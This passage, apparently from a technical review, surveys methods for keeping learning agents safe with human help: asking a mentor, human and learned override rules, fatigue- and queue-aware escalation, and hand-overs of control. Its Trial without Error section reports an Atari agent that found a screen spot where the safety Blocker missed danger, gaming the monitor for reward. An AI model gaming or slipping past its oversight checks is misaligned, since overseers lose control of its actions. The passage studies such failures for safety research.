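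$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per round shrink towards zero, which is too weak when mistakes cannot be undone. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each round looks almost perfect on average, but it has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

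The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. To use an answer again, it needs some link between one situation and another, which the paper calls *local generalisation*:

$$\big|\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x)\big)-\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x')\big)\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Here $x$ is the current input, $x'$ is another input, $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between their numerical descriptions, and $L$ is a constant. The left side is the change in safety when the agent copies the mentor's action for $x'$ instead of the one for $x$. If $L$ is 0.5 and the distance is 0.02, copying adds at most one percentage point of risk.

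### When asking rarely means near-certain catastrophe

Local generalisation alone does not guarantee that an agent can avoid catastrophe if it rarely asks for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero, its regret can approach 1. In the worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

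The proof uses inputs between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about which is safe in the next.

Suppose there are a million rounds and 31,623 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It learns the safe action in at most 3% of the sections and has to guess in the others. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0008%, but the agent makes about 484,000 wrong guesses, so it has a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 100 million rounds, a million sections and 10,000 questions, that chance falls to about 4 in a million.

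### A mentor whose policy the agent can learn

That proof depends on a mentor whose actions follow no overall pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The class of rules of the form "approve refunds up to some amount" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves a refund of €80 and refuses one of €20.

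For a class with finite VC dimension, the result also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated in one place. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This dimension is infinite for refund rules if amounts can take any value, because the adversary can keep choosing amounts in the range where the agent is still unsure.

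The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In every round, it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Search the record of unfamiliar cases for the most similar one in which the mentor took that action. If even that case is too different, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and add the new case to the record.
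4. If the case is similar enough, take the proposed action.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check keeps each mistake nearly harmless. Suppose the agent makes at most 100 mistakes, $L$ is 0.5 and the check accepts distances up to 0.001. Each mistake then adds at most 0.05 percentage points of risk, so all 100 add at most 5 percentage points. The check counts only cases with the same action, so if the agent proposes to delete an account, it ignores similar requests in which the mentor kept the account, however many there are.

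With these steps, the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both approach zero as $T$ grows. If one number describes each input, a run with 1,000 times as many rounds needs about 316 times as many questions and has about a tenth of the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total regret can fall in a longer run because the designer chooses the settings for the planned length and makes the similarity check stricter for longer runs.

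### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to Markov decision processes in which some actions are irreversible, the number of states is infinite and nobody resets the agent. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the agent's total reward. If the mentor reaches Heaven at the first step and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is $T-1$, almost the worst possible.

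The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

The first takes a learner designed to see the right action after every round and shows it the right action in only a random sample of $k$ of the $T$ rounds. This multiplies the bound on its mistakes by about $T/k$. For example, if the original learner makes at most 5 mistakes and the new one asks for the right action in 1 round out of 20, the new one makes at most about 100 mistakes on average.

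The second reduction adds the similarity check to turn a learner that makes few mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe. It works with any suitable learner, whereas the 2024 proof covers one algorithm.

The third shows that an agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee has to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Some of those functions represent the chances of moving from one state to another. An agent that does well on all of them must visit nearly the same states as the mentor, and therefore earns nearly the same reward. The result would be false for a single environment, where an agent could stay safe by doing nothing useful.

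The final bounds on regret and the number of questions both grow in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the state description. This is slower than $T$, but only slightly if $n$ is large. The table shows the share of rounds with a question, ignoring constants and the complexity of the policy class.

| Dimensions | Share after a million rounds | Rounds until the share is 10% |
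|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The reason is that the agent needs a familiar case near every state it may visit. Having one within a distance of 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand cases in one dimension, a million in two and a billion in three. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier bound for environments without permanent mistakes has the same exponent, which suggests that this growth comes from the size of the space and not from irreversibility. They also suggest giving the agent existing records of the mentor's work so it has less to ask about. The shop's past conversations are such records.

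### Other ways to use a helper

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how an advisor would act in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action at least occasionally. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible, and delegates to the advisor if not.

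In the example with two environments, the agent considers both possible at first. An advisor in the first would never take $b$, and one in the second would never take $a$, so neither action passes the check and the agent delegates. The advisor takes $a$, which rules out the second environment, so the agent can take $a$ by itself from then on.

Because the agent learns about both the environment and the advisor, it can come close to the best possible policy even if the advisor is usually mediocre. The bound on the number of delegations also grows slowly with the planning period, rising only 10-fold when the period is 10,000 times as long. However, it rises more than 1,000-fold when there are 100 times as many hypotheses. The proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

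*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of help. Its agent specifies a policy and requests a trial run, called a roll-out. The shop could run these on a copy of its database. In a large class of environments with traps, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, while the number of roll-out steps grows only with $\log T$. Plaut and colleagues object that both quantities become proportional to $T$ in the worst case, because the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

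*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent. The agent collects world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is best. To decide whether to ask for help, it randomly samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks the mentor for help when the mentor would do better under the sampled models by more than a random margin, or when the agent's own worst-case result is zero.

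In the limit, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero. It is also unlikely to be the first to cause any event that has never happened before, even if the designer has not thought of the event. Take the erased database. The agent's models include one that matches the real world exactly until someone erases the database, after which all reward is zero. No evidence can count against this model while the database exists, so the agent keeps planning for it if $\beta$ is high enough. The probability that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most

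$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the initial probability of that model. If $w_E$ is 1 in 1,000, a $\beta$ of 0.99999 keeps the risk below 1%. The guarantee covers events that a computer can recognise within set limits on time and memory, and it requires the true environment to be among the agent's models. The agent is also impossible to compute in general, and the results on reward give no rate at which it catches up with the mentor.

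*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also uses uncertainty about the world to decide when to return control to a mentor. It proves that regret relative to the best of several mentors grows more slowly than time, and gives a similar guarantee about unprecedented events. It leaves a version that a computer could run to future work.

| Work | What the helper does | What the agent needs beforehand | Result |
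|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Acts when asked, never enters a trap and is sometimes optimal | A finite list of possible environments and advisors | Near-optimal reward with few delegations |
| Maillard and colleagues | Tries out policies that the agent specifies | A finite number of states | Low regret unless irreversible actions are very bad |
| Cohen and Hutter | Acts when asked | A set of models that includes the true one | At least the mentor's performance in the limit, and rarely a first-time event |
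| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Acts when asked | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a measure of similarity | Regret and questions both grow more slowly than time |

### Safe mentors and familiar situations

Guarantees that compare the agent with its mentor do not ensure that the agent is safer than the mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with no regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can do a high-stakes job safely, it may be better not to use an agent for it. They also treat the mentor's policy as fixed, which rules out a person who gets tired or answers the same question differently on another day.

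The mentor in these theorems demonstrates what to do rather than approving the agent's plan. This difference matters because, as Cohen and Hutter warn, a person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never carry out themselves. Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which most testers let a dangerous command through, supports that concern. The shop's agent should therefore ask staff how to handle an unfamiliar request before showing them its own proposal.

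Without a mentor, the agent may still have the option of doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that abstains when an input looks too unfamiliar to experiment with safely. If all inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's regret grows more slowly than time. The paper also proves that no agent can achieve this if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent then has no safe way to start learning.

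The similarity measure is the hardest requirement to meet. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description must place the two far apart. The agent has to measure distances in this description perfectly, though it doesn't need to know the full description. This amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which they call a major open problem.

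"Please cancel my order" and "please cancel my account" differ by one word, so a simple measure of text similarity would put them close together. If the distance is 0.05 and copying the first answer is certain to cause irreparable harm in the second case, $L$ has to be at least 20. The bound on regret is proportional to $L$, so an $L$ of 20 makes it 40 times as high as an $L$ of 0.5 would. The designer could define distance by what an action changes and whether staff can reverse it, as well as by the customer's words. Plaut and colleagues note that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the mentor's policy is simple.

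Assuming that the agent knows a class of policies containing the mentor's is weaker than assuming it knows the mentor's policy, but even the weaker assumption can be false. If staff judge refunds partly by a customer's tone of voice and the agent sees only a transcript, no policy based on the transcript matches theirs. A larger class is more likely to contain the mentor's policy, but the agent takes longer to learn from it. Building the list of candidate policies also takes a lot of computation, and the 2025 paper describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use.

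### How the guarantee differs from a limit

A CMDP can also limit the probability of a catastrophe, but the limit has to cover the entire time the agent operates, because small daily risks add up.

The larger difference is in what happens during learning. Plaut and colleagues discuss two CMDP methods that satisfy unknown limits throughout learning. Both need a policy known to be safe, regular resets, and a measurement of the cost. The agent that asks for help needs none of these, but it does need the mentor and the similarity measure.

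Another difference is that a CMDP lets the shop set a numerical limit on harm or escalations. The theorems about asking instead use the mentor's performance as the safety standard, and they bound how fast the number of questions grows without setting a fixed budget. An agent could ask 500 questions on its first day without contradicting the theorems, even if the shop has staff to answer only 20. A hard budget could break the guarantee, because an agent that ran out of questions would have to act alone in unfamiliar situations.

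### Overriding the learner during training

The agents discussed so far decide for themselves when to involve a person. A person can also watch an agent as it learns and block its dangerous actions. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games, each with an event defined as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

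A person watched every frame for about four hours and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and used it in the person's place for the rest of training. Unlike most of the shields and masks described earlier, the Blocker learned its rule from examples.

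There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001 with it. An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed after 16 million frames. The agent could earn more points by dying and repeating the first level, and it found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker let through one-twentieth as many deaths.

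Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that could cause catastrophes but received large penalties for them, and these agents never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, the probability that a trained agent would choose a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%, probably because the network lost what it had learned about the danger once it stopped encountering it. Penalties during training therefore cannot replace a block that stays in place.

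The main obstacle is the human time. It equals

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to check one action, $\rho$ is the number of actions checked for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, $\rho$ would have been about 100,000 and the same work would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the paper estimates at least a year.

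The shop would face the same problem. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, each check takes 10 seconds and the Blocker needs 120 catastrophic examples, staff would have to check 1.2 million actions, which takes about 3,300 hours. At 100 requests a day, with one action each, collecting those actions would take 33 years. The shop could instead create dangerous cases in a test system. Saunders and colleagues also suggest calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but the detector must never miss such a region.

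A rule can replace the person if the designer has a safe backup policy. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, propose a method called SAILR that compares the predicted danger of the agent's action with that of the backup. It overrides the agent if

$$Q_C(s,a)-Q_C(s,\mu)>\eta$$

where $Q_C$ is the predicted chance of later failure, $\mu$ now stands for the backup policy and $\eta$ is a tolerance. The comparison matters in states that are already dangerous. If failure is 90% likely with the backup and 90% likely with the agent's action, an override would achieve nothing, so SAILR lets the agent continue.

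For training, SAILR treats each override as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1, so the agent can learn with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a multiplier. Wagener and colleagues prove that the agent is as safe as the backup, even after the designer removes the override, if the tolerance is zero, the danger estimates are accurate or too cautious, and training finds the best policy. The tolerance has to be small because, with a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.0001 can add one percentage point to the chance of failure, and a tolerance of 0.01 can add 100. The agent also loses reward if the best policy would often trigger an override.

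In tests with a simulated running robot, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer safety violations during training than constrained policy optimisation and a multiplier method. One version used a simple rule based on the predicted height of part of the robot. It had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the rule. They think the rule sometimes blocked every action the agent could take, so the agent could not learn a safe alternative. Versions that looked several steps ahead stayed safe.

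For the shop, the natural backup is to escalate. Escalation should be one of the agent's own actions, so that the agent always has an allowed choice and can learn to escalate before the software intervenes. The rule takes no human time during training, but every escalation does, unless the shop trains the agent on past requests.

Newer systems for robots aim to reduce the need for human monitoring. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), earlier methods that combine human takeovers with reinforcement learning generally rely on a person to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its method trains a second agent to do all three and then return control, though a person can still take over in an emergency.

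## Human workload, queues and changes of control

Most of the methods so far assume a person who is always free and always equally reliable. In practice, each escalation affects later ones because it can tire the person, lengthen the queue of requests or change the course of a task that the agent will later resume.

Suppose the shop's staff make no errors on the first 20 escalated requests of the day, but then tire and get 10% of the rest wrong. If the agent escalates all 100 requests, staff make 8 errors on the last 80. The agent would make only 6.7 on its own, so escalating everything is no longer a safe policy to fall back on. The shop does best if the first 20 escalations are the 10 risky requests and 10 of the unusual ones, which leaves 1.7 errors. After that, escalating an unusual request gains nothing, and escalating a routine one raises the chance of error from 1% to 10%. The agent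 therefore needs to track how much work it has already sent to staff and save some escalations for risky requests that arrive late in the day.

### A model of fatigue

FALCON, the fatigue-aware method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a CMDP whose state consists of the current case and the number of cases the person has already handled. This count rises by one when the person answers and stays the same when the AI does. It resets to zero at the start of each episode to represent a night's rest. The reward is 1 for a correct answer from either the person or the AI.

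The person's accuracy after $n$ cases is

$$w(n)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2 & \text{if } n\le n_{\text{peak}}\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(n-n_{\text{mid}})}} & \text{if } n>n_{\text{peak}}\end{cases}$$

where $w_0$, $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the initial, highest and lowest accuracy. The first line describes a short warm-up. The second describes a decline that is steepest at $n_{\text{mid}}$ cases, with $k$ setting how sudden it is.

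In one of the paper's example curves, with $k=0.09$ and an episode of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% after 5 cases and can fall to 50%. It is still 94.5% after 50 cases. The decline is steepest after 100 cases, when accuracy is 72.5%, and by 150 cases accuracy is close to 50%.

This person would get about 72% of all 200 cases right. The AI in the paper's main image test was right 65% of the time. If the person takes any 100 cases and the AI takes the rest, the person gets about 91 right and the AI about 65, or 78% overall. Even a random split is better than leaving all the cases to either one, because the person stops before the worst of their decline in accuracy.

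FALCON limits the person's share of the work from above and below. For a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues require the person to handle between 55% and 65% of cases. Training uses PPO-Lagrangian with a multiplier for each limit. If $H$ is the person's current share, the updates are

$$\lambda_u\leftarrow\max\big(0,\lambda_u+\alpha(H-0.65)\big),\qquad \lambda_l\leftarrow\max\big(0,\lambda_l+\alpha(0.55-H)\big)$$

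where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the person handles 70% of cases, $\lambda_u$ rises and makes escalating more expensive. If the person handles 50%, $\lambda_l$ rises and gives the policy a bonus for escalating. A designer can therefore choose the coverage directly instead of searching for a confidence threshold that happens to produce it.

### Accuracy at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image datasets: Cifar100 (everyday objects in 100 classes), Chaoyang (colon tissue in four classes), Flickr10K (photographs labelled with one of eight emotions), and MiceBone (microscope images of collagen fibres in mouse bone, in three classes). They compared it with one-stage and two-stage versions of ordinary learning to defer, and with L2D-Pop and EA-L2D, which adapt to an unfamiliar expert using a sample of that expert's answers.

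An accuracy-coverage curve shows the accuracy of the AI and the person together at every coverage, from 0% (the person decides everything) to 100% (the AI does). The area under the curve summarises the whole range in one number. The table gives this area multiplied by 100.

| Method | Cifar100 | Chaoyang | Flickr10K | MiceBone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | 70.9 | 83.2 | 63.1 | 84.6 |
| Two-stage | 70.5 | 83.2 | 61.8 | 84.6 |
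| L2D-Pop | 71.0 | 82.7 | 62.7 | 84.0 |
| EA-L2D | 66.3 | 82.4 | 63.3 | 84.6 |
| FALCON | 74.0 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 86.1 |

FALCON beat the next best method by 3.0 points on Cifar100 and by between 0.9 and 1.5 points elsewhere. Each training episode used a new fatigue curve, drawn at random from a range. Zhang and colleagues then tested three specific fatigue patterns on Cifar100, both with further training on the pattern (fine-tuned) and without it (zero-shot).

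| Pattern | Best other method, fine-tuned | FALCON, fine-tuned | Best other method, zero-shot | FALCON, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above 80% | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Normal fatigue | 73.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |

FALCON did better without fine-tuning than the other methods did with it, so a shop might not need to measure each employee's fatigue curve. Its lead after fine-tuning grew from 0.8 to 5.0 points as fatigue increased.

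Better timing can explain little of this lead. The simulated person's accuracy depends only on how many cases they have handled. With the example curve, a person who takes 100 cases gets about 91 right on average, whichever images they are and whenever they arrive. Fatigue therefore affects how many cases the person should take, but not which ones. At a given coverage, the best policy is to escalate the images the AI is most likely to get wrong, so FALCON was probably better at picking those, possibly because the other methods trained on simulated human answers to every image in an episode. Many of those answers would have come from a more tired person than the one the methods later worked with. Timing would matter more if fatigue reduced accuracy most on hard cases, and Zhang and colleagues plan to let the effect of fatigue vary with the case.

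All the people in these tests were simulated. In one test, Zhang and colleagues simulated a person classifying the colon tissue whose performance declined along a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms. Those radiologists found 78% of cancers at first and 66% after 100 readings. FALCON again did best. The rate of decline was realistic, but real people may also slow down, miss particular kinds of cases or begin to agree with the AI as they tire.

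The results also provide little evidence about safety, because the limit applies only to human effort. Mistakes lower the reward, but the method neither caps their number nor penalizes serious ones more heavily. In the colon test, mistaking a cancer for normal tissue reduced the reward no more than confusing two kinds of benign growth. To control harm, the designer would have to add a separate measure of harm with its own limit, which might be impossible to meet when the person is tired.

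### When escalated requests have to wait

A limit on the day's total also does not control when escalations happen. If the shop's agent escalates 17 requests in a day, they take 85 minutes of staff time regardless of when they arrive. A member of staff can deal with each one almost at once if they are spread evenly over the day, but if all 17 come in together after a delivery failure, the last customer waits 80 minutes before anyone looks at the request.

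Saketos and colleagues include this waiting time in the decision. In their experiments, one question arrives each round. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the expert's queue. The expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions.

Let $p_j$ be the agent's accuracy at confidence level $j$, and $b$ the number of questions already waiting. The best policy is to escalate if

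$$p_j<1-\frac{M_t(b)}{c_w}$$

where $c_w$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $M_t(b)$ is the full cost of escalating at round $t$. This is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all later costs from having one more question in the queue. In the last round, no later escalations can be held up, and the full cost with these settings is

$$M_T(b)=0.25+0.03\left(\frac{b+1}{0.35}-1\right).$$

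The part in brackets is the average number of rounds the new question spends in the queue. The threshold is 69% if the queue is empty, 52% if two questions are waiting, 35% if four are and 18% if six are. An agent that is 60% likely to be right should therefore escalate if nobody is waiting and answer if four questions are. In earlier rounds, the threshold never exceeds 69%.

This policy gives the lowest total cost but doesn't limit harm. When many questions arrive at once, the threshold falls and the agent answers more questions it is unsure about. When the queue is full, the agent has to answer every new question itself, however unsure it is. For requests where a mistake would be serious, the shop would need another option, such as holding the request until the queue has room.

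The queue also slows learning, because the agent gets no feedback on an escalated question until the expert has reviewed it. KL-PBD, Saketos and colleagues' pessimistic method, calculates the thresholds from its cautious estimates of accuracy and updates them as reviews come in. This caution normally leads to more escalations but occasionally to fewer, because the method also uses the same estimates to calculate the cost of lengthening the queue.

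The algorithm's regret is its extra loss compared with the best policy that has the same queue but knows the true accuracies. With $K$ confidence levels and $T$ questions, regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so handling 100 times as many questions multiplies the bound by about 10. If every accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows only with $\log T$. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

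On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed. A policy that treated the share of answers in agreement as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious version of KL-PBD on these questions. On two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement was a better predictor of being right, the policy did about as well as KL-PBD itself. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse whenever reviews took more than one round.

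These experts were also simulated, and reviews took as long for easy questions as for hard ones. The experts could be busy but never tired, whereas FALCON models fatigue in a person who is always available. A real queue would probably cause both waiting and fatigue, since staff who work through a long queue get fewer breaks.

### Learning which expert to ask

A shop with several staff also has to choose whom to ask. Standard training methods need every expert's answer to every example, which means 5,000 answers for five people and 1,000 past requests. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to at most one answer per request.

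The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules for assigning requests. For each past request, it picks an expert at random, then asks that expert with a probability that depends on how much the candidate rules disagree about that expert. To avoid bias, it gives more weight to answers that were less likely to be collected. It discards rules that do clearly worse than the best one. In tests, it matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40% of the queries.

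The budget applies only during training, so the finished rule could send every difficult request to the same person. Saketos and colleagues cite 2024 work by Alves and colleagues that limits each expert's workload, using error estimates made beforehand.

### Sharing control of one task

In a task such as driving, a person who takes over keeps control for a while, and their actions determine the situation in which the machine resumes control. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) trains two policies for such tasks. A *triage policy* decides who acts in each state, and a machine policy decides how the machine acts when it has control. The human's policy is fixed.

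The triage policy compares the expected total cost of giving control to each of them. For controller $d$, either the human or the machine, this is

$$Q(s,d)=c_d+\mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a)+v(s')\big]$$

where $c_d$ is a charge for using that controller, $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the action $a$ they take, and $v(s')$ is the expected cost from the next state onwards. The triage policy usually gives control to whoever has the lower total and sometimes tries the other during training.

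Training has two stages. The first uses records of the human acting alone, so it needs no risky trials. In the second, the human and the machine act together. This stage is necessary because hand-overs can change how people behave in ways the records don't include.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-lane driving task. The penalty was 2 for driving over grass, 4 for driving over a stone, and 10 for driving into a cell with another car. A simple program that looked only one step ahead played the human.

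| Test | What the human overlooks | What the machine overlooks | Charge per step of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cars | Grass | None |
| 2 | Cars | Nothing | 1 for the machine |
| 3 | Grass, and cars at the moment of a switch | Stones | 1 for the human |

In the first test, the pair had a lower cost than either driver alone, and the machine was in control about 45% of the time. In the second test, which represents a person who wants to keep driving, the machine was in control about 25% of the time and took over only to avoid danger.

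The third test shows why the second stage of training can matter. A machine policy trained to drive alone came to a stone it couldn't recognise, so the triage policy gave control to the human. The human was inattentive at that moment and steered into another car's cell. The jointly trained machine had learned to keep control there. In the other two tests, where switching didn't affect the human, a machine trained alone did about as well as one jointly trained.

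The second stage took 200,000 episodes in the third test, far more than real people could take part in. A designer would therefore need a simulated person who reacts realistically to hand-overs, and finding out how people react is the difficult part.

### The cost of switching

A cost for changing controllers differs from a cost for using one because it depends on who had control before, so the state has to include who is in control now. If each change costs $k$, control should pass to the other party only if that lowers the expected total cost, not counting this change, by more than $k$. Otherwise, whoever has control should keep it, even if the other would be slightly better at the next step.

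Suppose a conversation with one of the shop's customers has three steps. A person in control saves the equivalent of 4 minutes at each of the first and third steps but loses 1 minute at the second. Each change of control takes 2 minutes, because the person has to read what has happened or write the agent a summary. If the agent starts in control and the shop always uses whoever is better at the current step, control changes three times and the net saving is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 minutes. If the person takes over at the first step and stays, the net saving is 4 − 1 + 4 − 2 = 5 minutes.

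*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) reduces switching by restricting when it can happen. A learned manager chooses which of two drivers controls a car, and that driver continues until the car breaks a rule about speed, distance to other vehicles or collisions. The manager then chooses again and may keep the same driver. The manager earns reward when the car reaches its destination and loses some for each broken rule, with the largest penalty for a collision. It doesn't need to know how either driver makes decisions.

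The manager was tested at a simulated crossroads with two other cars, which did not try to avoid the team's car unless they were following it. Both of the team's drivers were simulated and followed fixed rules, but their vision could be impaired. For example, one driver might overlook distant cars at night, and the other might miss cars of a certain colour. When one driver made no errors, the manager learned to rely on that driver. When both made errors, the best team's performance was about 187% of what the better driver achieved alone.

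The number of interventions was a misleading measure of these teams. A driver who crashes early ends the episode and so breaks fewer rules, which can make a bad driver seem to need little supervision. The shop could make the same mistake if it counted escalations but overlooked customers who gave up before reaching a person.

### Handing over too late

The manager acts only after the car has broken a rule, when it may be too late for any driver to help. The simulated drivers try to stay at least 10 metres from other vehicles, and Fuchs and colleagues give the manager similar limits. The car brakes at 1.8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop from its top speed of 9.5 metres per second. If the manager first acts when a stationary obstacle is 10 metres ahead, even a perfect driver can stop in time only from speeds below 6 metres per second.

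A person also needs time to understand the situation. If that takes two seconds, the car travels another 19 metres before it starts to brake, so the hand-over has to begin at least 44 metres from the obstacle. The agent should therefore consider the state the person will face when they are ready to act, rather than the current state.

Fuchs and colleagues explain that the chance of failure depends on which outcomes earlier decisions have left open. At some points, both drivers would have taken the same action, so the manager's choice made no difference. This is one reason a manager that chose at random did fairly well in some tests. Left turns had more moments when the choice mattered, and the trained manager had a larger lead there.

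The low ratings after Taobao's hand-overs triggered by customer frustration suggest that conversations have a similar problem. By the time a customer is frustrated, as when a car is already too close, the best time to hand over may have passed.

A manager's performance is also limited by its team. *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) tested a manager with two trained agents that took turns moving through a grid in which some cells ended the task in failure. The manager's score was the number of steps plus the number of interventions, so lower was better. In a grid of hallways, the manager matched the calculated best possible score or came within half a point of it. In a maze, teams of two cautious agents scored 17 when 14 was possible, because neither agent would take the short route past a dangerous cell. Every agent could reach the goal safely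 on its own, so these tests measured efficiency and not the prevention of failures.

### Advice that people may ignore

An agent can also leave control with the person and give advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a machine that recommends an action or stays silent at each step. The paper calls staying silent "deferring", which is a confusing term for this subject. The person follows a recommendation with probability $\theta(s,a)$, called the *adherence level*, which can depend on the situation and the action. If they reject it, they choose among the other actions in their usual proportions.

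The best advice can differ from the best action when staff don't always follow advice. Suppose a full refund is worth 10 points to the shop, but staff follow that advice only half the time and otherwise do something worth 2 points. Recommending the refund then earns 6 points on average. If a replacement is worth 8 points and staff follow that advice 90% of the time, with the same 2-point result otherwise, recommending the replacement earns 7.4.

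Constant advice is annoying, so Chen and colleagues consider two ways to reduce it. The first is a penalty $\beta$ for each recommendation. They prove that when the best policy under this penalty gives advice, giving it and continuing with the best advice yields a return at least $\beta$ higher than leaving the person alone from then on. The second is a CMDP that limits the average number of recommendations per episode, with $\beta$ as the multiplier.

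The test was a simple game in which a simulated player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. One type of player concentrated on collecting stars and the other on avoiding walls. When each recommendation carried a penalty of 0.3, the machine mostly advised the star-collecting player near walls and the wall-avoiding player near stars. The machine first explored the game without a fixed goal, and could then calculate nearly optimal policies for limits of one to five recommendations without more data. A competing method trained for a limit of one could not do this. The same flexibility would help a shop whose staff numbers change.

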